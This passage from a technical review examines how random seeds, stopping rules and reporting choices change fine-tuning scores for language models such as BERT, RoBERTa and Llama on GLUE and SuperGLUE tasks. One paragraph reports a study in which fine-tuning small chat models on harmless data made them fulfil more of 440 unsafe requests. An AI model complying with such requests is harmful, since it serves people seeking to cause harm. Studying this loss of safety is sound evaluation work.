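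On GLUE's RTE, the noise from evaluating on only 277 pairs would give RoBERTa-large a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, close to the 1.5 observed. For Llama, this noise would give only 1.4 points, compared with the 3.3 observed. A single bad run could explain the difference, since one run ten points below nine equal ones gives a standard deviation of 3. On CB, the spread of RoBERTa-large is about two examples. Llama varied less there but was 21 points less accurate, so a small spread alone is not a good reason to choose a model.

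Yuan and Zobel trained each model with 100 seeds and found much larger spreads in information retrieval (search and related tasks). For labelling sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.5 points for BERT, 8.3 for RoBERTa and 10.0 for XLNet, a model of similar size. These runs lasted up to ten epochs and used early stopping, but it evidently did not prevent the instability. Older methods such as logistic regression gave the same result every time.

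For comparison, they estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement and scores the same trained model on each sample. The resulting standard deviations were about a tenth as large. Bootstrapping measures how precisely we know one trained model's accuracy, but not how much accuracy will differ in the next run.

Failed runs probably explain much of this as well. On yes-or-no questions, BART, a model that can also generate text, averaged 70% accuracy with a standard deviation of 10.9 points. About 59% of the answers are "yes". If half the runs always answered "yes" and the other half reached 81%, the mean and standard deviation would almost match the published ones. The single BART model that Yuan and Zobel used for the bootstrap scored only 60%, so it had probably failed, yet the bootstrap gave it a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. T5,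 another such model, varied by only 1.6 points between seeds.

Yuan and Zobel conclude that transformer scores are often effectively unknown, and that published gains of one or two points are not valid without several seeds. Their conclusion about gains is sound for small datasets, but their conclusion about scores applies mainly to settings under which many runs fail. They did not tune the settings for each model, and better settings might have removed most of the spread in scores, as happened with BERT on RTE.

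### Runs with the same accuracy but different answers

Models can have the same accuracy but give different answers. If two models are each right on a different half of the test set, they disagree on every example, yet both score 50% and the standard deviation of their accuracy is zero. Du and Nguyen therefore compared the standard deviation with six other measures of instability. Three compare the models' predictions, using the share of examples on which two models disagree, a standard statistic for agreement among several raters, or the distance between the probabilities the models assign. The other three compare the vectors inside the networks.

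The measures can rank training methods differently. Mixout, which randomly swaps in pretrained weights during training, had the smallest standard deviation on MRPC of the five methods tested, at 0.7 points. But its runs disagreed on 8.8% of the examples, more than those of any other method except ordinary fine-tuning. Only resetting the top layers before training improved on ordinary fine-tuning by every measure. On RTE, it lowered the disagreement from 13.8% to 10.0%.

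Du and Nguyen found that the measures agree best when the models are very unstable. They recommend starting with the standard deviation and adding finer measures when it is low. The measures of internal vectors need some care because failed runs look more stable on them than successful ones. The weights in failed runs have hardly moved from the pretrained values, so the internal vectors remain similar.

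Llama's accuracy on SuperGLUE's RTE had a standard deviation of only 2.8 points across seeds, but two runs gave different answers to 28% of the pairs. Someone who compares only average accuracy can ignore this disagreement, but it matters to someone who will use one of the models to make decisions about individual cases, since retraining with another seed would change more than a quarter of those decisions.

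### Runs that differ only on unfamiliar examples

Runs sometimes agree on the usual validation set but have learned different rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI for a fixed three epochs. They did not use the MNLI validation set to choose anything, and every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on it. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples, and the 100 runs were either all right or all wrong on 72%.

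They then tested the models on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from the same words. A model that uses this shortcut will conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples like this, which swap the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. On another type, where a phrase such as "behind the manager" modifies one of the nouns, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

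McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later supporting evidence that the runs that used the shortcut and those that did better on HANS lay in separate low-loss regions of weight space. Training longer within one region would not necessarily move a model to the other.

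Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in several models and on more datasets. They trained each model with ten seeds and tested it on standard inference datasets and on special sets that each probe one ability. The table gives some of their BERT results, in points. It splits the total standard deviation into the square roots of the two parts from the formula above, so the squares of these values add up to the square of the total.

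| Test set | Total | Independent changes | Changes shared between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SICK | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Inferences about numbers | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

Individual answers to HANS were no less stable than answers to MNLI, but they changed together. HANS sentences come from templates, so a model that misreads one sentence usually misreads the others from the same template. Thousands of such examples therefore provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated examples would. Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to report both parts of the variance, the part from individual answers changing independently and the part from answers changing together.

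Stopping at the best MNLI checkpoint also leaves accuracy on the number problems largely to chance. During training, accuracy on MNLI had rank correlations above 0.95 with accuracy on other standard sets, but low correlations with accuracy on some special sets. Accuracy on the number problems could change dramatically between neighbouring checkpoints while MNLI accuracy changed smoothly.

To see whether a more suitable validation set would help, Zhou and colleagues used 80% of each special set to choose the checkpoint and the remaining 20% to test it. On the number problems, mean accuracy rose from 41.1% to 48.2%, and the standard deviation fell from 3.5 to 2.6 points. On SICK, the mean rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, but the standard deviation more than doubled, from 0.55 to 1.26 points. On HANS, the standard deviation barely changed. Choosing checkpoints on relevant examples can improve average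 accuracy, but different seeds still produce different results.

Jordan found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Their true accuracy varied between seeds by 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

Seeds can also change behaviour that the fine-tuning task doesn't test. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small chat models on harmless questions and answers, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. Each model's harmfulness score was the share of requests it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, five copies of Llama-3.2-1B that differed only in their training seed scored between 0.73 and 0.82 after four epochs, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of this range came from randomness in generating the answers, since the models did not always output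 the most probable next word.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of two widely used datasets. In all four cases, fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful, and further epochs either raised the harmfulness score or left it about the same. When they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, the scores were much lower. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether training for more epochs makes fine-tuned models more harmful. Scores differed by as much as nine points between seeds, so two teams that each trained a single model could easily reach opposite conclusions.

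## Reproducing a published score and reporting your own

Published accuracies for the larger BERT model, fine-tuned on RTE for three epochs, range from 50.9% to 77.3%. The scores can differ this much without anyone having made a mistake, because some are averages and others are the best of many runs.

### One recipe, scores from 50.9% to 77.3%

It can take some work to find out what a published score describes. Dodge and colleagues compared their result with an earlier score of 70.4%. They took that score from Liu and colleagues, who had credited it to Devlin and colleagues. But all eight BERT scores in the table row that contains it also appear in *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), a paper about training one model on several tasks at once. Each score in that paper is the median of at least 20 runs, and the researchers used the validation set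 to decide, for each task, whether to give the lower layers a smaller learning rate. The 70.4% is therefore probably a median from a slightly different training procedure.

The table lists this score with the others. All the runs lasted three epochs.

| Report | Accuracy | Summary of runs | Batch size | Bias correction | Checkpoint scored | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | 50.9% | Mean of 25 | 16 | No | Last | Validation set |
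| Mosbach and colleagues | 67.5% | Best of the same 25 | 16 | No | Last | Validation set |
| Zhang and colleagues | 69.5% | Mean of 20 | 32 | Yes | Best of ten evaluations | Separate half of the validation set |
| Phang and colleagues | 70.0% | Best of 20 | 24 | No | Not stated | Validation set |
| *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* | 70.4% | Median of at least 20 | 32 | Not stated | Not stated | Validation set |
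| Dodge and colleagues | 77.3% | Best of 625 | 16 | No | Not stated | Validation set |

The first two rows are the only pair that differs in just one respect. Both come from the same 25 runs, and reporting the best run instead of the mean raises the score by 16.6 points. The median changes little when a few runs fail, but drops sharply once more than half do.

Failed runs explain most of the low mean. A model that always gives the same answer scores 53% or 47% on the validation set, depending on the answer. The runs by Mosbach and colleagues averaged 50.9%, so no more than about a fifth of them can have reached the mid-60s. The missing bias correction is a likely cause, but probably not the only one. When Zhang and colleagues left it out, only 48% of their runs scored below 55%. The two teams used different batch sizes, and their programs may have differed in other ways.

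The number of runs could explain the highest score, 77.3%. Suppose accuracy follows a normal distribution with the mean of 69.5% and standard deviation of 2.5 points that Zhang and colleagues measured. The best score would then average about 74.2% over 20 runs and about 77.2% over 625. The close match is partly luck, because many of the 625 runs failed and the standard deviation was measured on a test set of only 139 pairs. But the calculation shows that equally good models can have a reported mean of 69.5% or a reported maximum of 77.3%.

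By the same calculation, 70.0% is low for the best of 20 runs. Phang and colleagues also report a second figure for what appears to be the same experiment, in a table of results with at most 5,000 training examples per task. That limit doesn't reduce RTE's training set, and the best of 20 runs scored 74.0%, with 11 more pairs correct. With only 1,000 training examples, the best of 20 scored 69.0%, one point below the 70.0% from the full training set. Readers can't tell from a maximum alone how much it would change with another 20 runs.

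We can't tell from these reports how much of the 26-point range comes from each cause, because any two teams differ in several respects at once and the causes interact. For example, choosing the best checkpoint helps little in a run that never learned the task, so the effect of the checkpoint rule depends on how many runs fail.

A team could separate most of the causes with 50 new runs, 25 with bias correction and 25 without. If they saved every checkpoint, they could vary the rule for choosing a checkpoint, the summary statistic and the evaluation data without further training.

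### The stopping rules behind published scores

Comparisons between models have the same problem, because each team chose its own stopping rule. For RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs, stopped early based on each task's validation score and reported the median of five runs. In *ELECTRA* (2020), Clark, Luong and colleagues reported the median of ten runs for a model pretrained to spot words that another network had replaced. They fine-tuned it for ten epochs on RTE and three on most other tasks, according to *Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA* (2021), which describes a reimplementation.

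Sometimes the rule changes within a single paper. *Training ELECTRA Augmented with Multi-word Selection* (2021) reports the best score from each run for the GLUE tasks, but the score at the end of the run for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. A rule can also change when others adopt it. *SAS* (2021) switched from 4 epochs to 20 on RTE and three other small tasks, on the advice of Mosbach and colleagues. They had scored the last checkpoint, but *SAS* used the best epoch.

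The next table compares these rules with those for three newer encoders: ModernBERT, Ettin (the models introduced in *Seq vs Seq*) and NeoBERT.

| Model | Epochs on RTE | Stopping rule and score reported |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (2018) | 3 | Fixed length; best of several restarts |
| RoBERTa (2019) | Up to 10 | Early stopping on the validation score; median of 5 runs |
| ELECTRA (2020) | 10 | Fixed length; median of 10 runs |
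| ELECTRA with multi-word selection (2021) | 5 | Fixed length, best evaluation kept; median of 15 runs |
| SAS (2021) | 20 | Fixed length, best epoch kept |
| ModernBERT (2024) | Up to 3 | Early stopping; limit chosen by a search |
| Ettin (2025) | 1 to 4 | Length chosen by a search; best of 160 settings |
| NeoBERT (2025) | Up to 10 | Early stopping after 15 evaluations without improvement |

The median of ten fixed-length runs has much less selection bias than the best result from 160 settings, but a results table usually labels both as accuracy on RTE. The three newest models also started from weights already fine-tuned on MNLI, which affects RTE scores more than any stopping rule discussed here.

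The details of a stopping rule also matter. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) stopped training the larger BERT after four epochs or after five evaluations without better validation accuracy. It evaluated the model every ten batches, so the patience covered only 50 updates. This worked well on the paper's own datasets, but on RTE it could end a slow-starting run before the model learned anything.

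*Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training of BERT Language Models* (2024) describes training for five epochs instead of three, at a lower learning rate, to "reduce the risk of lucky seeding". Both changes should make failed runs less common.

### When a score does not reproduce

Someone whose rerun gives a different score from the published one can look for the cause in this order:

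1. Find out what the published number describes, and recover the stopping rule from the code.
2. Train a few runs to their planned end, saving every checkpoint.
3. Apply the published rule and the rerun's own rule to the same runs.
4. Change the learning-rate schedule to match the published one.
5. Train with more seeds.

Before any training, simple arithmetic can help identify which data a published score comes from. RTE's validation set has 277 pairs, so a single run's accuracy must be a whole number divided by 277. Scores of 70.0%, 70.4% and 77.3% correspond to 194, 195 and 214 correct pairs, but no whole number gives 70.1%. Phang and colleagues list that score for BERT, and it comes from the official test set of 3,000 pairs. A score that doesn't fit the supposed dataset is probably an average or comes from other data.

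A model's official code can differ from its paper. Liu and colleagues describe fine-tuning RoBERTa for ten epochs. Zhang and colleagues list the settings from the official code, which specify 2,036 updates on RTE with batches of 16. That is about 13 epochs, although the settings for MRPC and CoLA come to ten. A run that followed the RTE schedule but stopped after ten epochs would end with its learning rate still at a quarter of its peak. According to the ELECTRA reimplementation, a bug in the original code made the layers' learning rates differ from the intended ones.

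Software versions also affect results. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hugging Face's library switched its default optimizer from Adam without bias correction to standard Adam on July 11, 2019, so the same script could produce many failed runs with an older version and few with a newer one.

Saving 30 checkpoints of the larger BERT at full precision takes about 41 gigabytes, or about 1.4 gigabytes each. To compare stopping rules, an experimenter only needs to save the model's scores at each checkpoint for each label on every validation and test example. For RTE's validation set, that is fewer than 20,000 numbers per run, which can later be used to try any measure, patience or longer evaluation interval. The weights are needed only to test the model on new examples.

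Dodge and colleagues released the results of all 2,100 of their runs, including the training loss at every update and at least 30 validation scores per run. Anyone can use these results to compare the last checkpoint with the best epoch or the best of 30 checkpoints in the same three-epoch runs. But the only scores are validation scores, so selection bias will favour rules that choose among more checkpoints.

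If the stopping rule is responsible for the gap, applying the published rule to the saved runs in the third step will close most of it. If most of the gap remains, the experimenter has to train new runs with the published schedule, because saved checkpoints can't substitute for them.

Adding more seeds comes last because it takes the most computing, but even the first comparison should use several. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, found almost no gain in accuracy, and built five more training sets to try to fix this. They repeated one configuration with new seeds only afterwards, and its score varied by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been trying to explain.

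The table gives the main sign of each cause.

| Possible cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| One score is a mean and the other a maximum | The published score is close to the rerun's best run but far above its mean |
| Different evaluation data | The published score is impossible on the supposed number of examples |
| Failed runs | Some runs score near 53% on RTE, and their training loss stays near 0.69 |
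| Different optimizer or other code | Training loss differs from the published curve from the first updates, despite the same schedule |
| Different checkpoint rule | The published rule closes the gap when applied to the saved runs |
| Different schedule | The gap remains under both rules but closes in runs with the published schedule |
| Chance | New seeds change the size or direction of the gap |

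A reproduced score can differ from the published one for several reasons at once. Comparing training curves is especially useful because a stopping rule can't affect the loss before it ends a run. If two programs use the same data and schedule but their average losses differ in the first hundred updates, the experimenter should look for a difference in the code before considering the stopping rule.

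### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two stopping rules with separate sets of runs, the experimenter needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per rule. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a test at the usual 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\Delta$, called 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84.

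Zhang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.5 points on RTE. With that standard deviation, detecting a one-point difference takes 2 × (2.8 × 2.5)² = 98 runs per rule, or 196 in all. The table gives the number of runs per rule, rounded up, for this and other standard deviations measured on RTE.

| Experiment on RTE | Standard deviation | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
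| Longer training, Zhang and colleagues | 1.9 | 57 | 15 | 7 |
| Three epochs, Zhang and colleagues | 2.5 | 98 | 25 | 11 |
| Three epochs, Mosbach and colleagues | 4.5 | 318 | 80 | 36 |
| Three epochs, Dodge and colleagues | 6.9 | 747 | 187 | 83 |

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. Failed runs cause most of the spread in the last two rows, so preventing them takes far less compute than averaging them out. The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, which they aren't when good and failed runs form two separate clusters.

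The standard deviation is hard to estimate from a few runs. The three seeds that Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They calculated that, at 90% power, they would need about 11 runs per configuration to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Both were more than they could run. These run counts are rough, because three normally distributed scores with this spread are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. With ten runs and a measured standard deviation of 2.5 points, the range would be about 1.7 to 4.6.

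Applying both rules to the same runs reduces the number dramatically. Each run then gives one difference between the two rules, and whatever makes the whole run good or bad cancels out. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores from the same run, the standard deviation of the differences is

$$\sigma_d = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

and the number of runs is $\bigl((z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma_d/\Delta\bigr)^2$. If $\sigma_d$ is 1 point, detecting a one-point difference takes about 8 runs in total instead of 196. A t-test, which allows for having to estimate $\sigma_d$ from so few runs, raises this to 10.

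A $\sigma_d$ of 1 point requires the two checkpoints to be very similar. If $\sigma$ is 2.5, the correlation has to be 0.92. Suppose the two checkpoints are equally accurate but disagree on $k$ of RTE's 277 pairs. If these disagreements are independent, the difference in measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}/277$, which is about 1 point for 8 disagreements and 2 points for 30. With 30 disagreements, the experiment would need about 31 runs, still far fewer than 196. When both rules choose the same checkpoint, the difference is zero, which reduces the spread further.

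Pairing helps much less when the two models come from runs with different schedules, such as a three-epoch run and a twenty-epoch run with the same seed. The runs share their starting weights and, at first, their data order, but their learning rates differ from the first update, and small differences between runs soon grow. In the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, fixing the starting weights removed at most 9% of the variance on RTE, and fixing the data order at most 6%. If the paired runs shared only these two portions of the variance, the correlation between their scores would be about 0.15. Detecting a one-point difference would then take about 84 pairs of runs, only slightly fewer than the 98 runs per rule needed without pairing.

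It therefore makes sense to compare checkpoint rules first, using a few complete runs, and then use more runs to compare planned lengths.

Reusing seeds can still give a rough check on a small difference. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on models for BabyLM, a competition in pretraining with little text. One of the competition's nine measures is the average score on seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks after fine-tuning. Changing only the fine-tuning seed raised this average by 0.37 to 0.58 points for three closely related models. The same model had the highest average with both seeds, but the other two swapped places. The change would move the overall score by 0.04 to 0.06 points, more than the 0.01 points between two neighbouring entries on the leaderboard.

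More seeds can't make up for a small test set. Averaging 98 runs gives a precise comparison of the two rules on RTE's 277 validation pairs, but the other rule might score higher on a different 277 pairs. Card and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, concluded that several GLUE test sets are too small for most attempted comparisons with the best existing models. Testing the rules on several datasets reduces this problem and also shows whether the result depends on the task.

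### What to report

A few sentences are enough to describe a stopping rule completely. Here is an example with invented results:

> We fine-tuned BERT-large on 2,241 RTE training pairs and held out 249 for validation. Each run lasted 10 epochs, or 1,410 updates with batches of 16. We used Adam with bias correction. The learning rate rose to 0.00002 over the first 141 updates and then fell linearly to zero. We measured validation accuracy after every epoch but did not stop any run early. We scored the last checkpoint on the 277 original validation pairs, which we used for nothing else. Over 20 seeds, the mean accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points and a range of 66.4% to 74.4%. No run failed. When we instead scored the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, the mean rose by 0.2 points, and the standard deviation of the differences was 1.3 points. We had chosen 10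 epochs over 3 and 20 because it gave the highest mean validation accuracy on five other seeds.

With early stopping, the description should also give the monitored measure, the patience, the minimum improvement and the treatment of ties. It should specify whether the program restored the best checkpoint and how long the runs lasted.

A paper should report both the mean and the best score, since they measure different things, along with the number of runs. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) goes further and recommends reporting the expected best validation score for each number of trials. Readers can calculate this if a paper lists the score of every run.

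The number of runs can also differ between results in the same paper. Phang and colleagues chose the best of 20 runs for their validation results on small tasks, but the best of 100 runs for the models they submitted to the official test. *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* warns readers to take its official test scores "with a grain of salt" because each came from a single training run.

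The team should also report how much tuning it did, including how many training lengths and other settings it tried. A paper that claims more stable training should test the difference in spread directly. Mosbach and colleagues did this with Levene's test, which compares variances, and found that results from their 20-epoch recipe varied significantly less on all three datasets.

Writing down the stopping rule and the smallest difference of interest before training makes it harder to pick whichever rule looks best afterwards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set targets in advance for a later experiment with reinforcement learning. One measure of instruction following improved by 9.1 points, which they reported as a real gain that fell short of their target.

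Changing only the seed can understate the uncertainty. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data sampling, starting weights and the choice of settings all markedly affected results. They recommend varying as many of these as possible. In the example above, the team could hold out a different 249 training pairs for each seed, without extra training runs.

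These recommendations apply to newer models too. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that mathematics scores depended on the seed, prompt wording, text-generation settings and even the hardware. The 2024 AIME competition, a popular test, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, more than each example in CB.

Checklists seem to have improved reporting. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson et al., 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist that language-processing conferences introduced in 2020. Papers reported more about validation results, summary statistics and training settings after its introduction. However, researchers said they would release their code for only 46% of submissions. The code and exact library versions are especially important for a stopping rule, because an unreported default can determine which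 checkpoint is tested.
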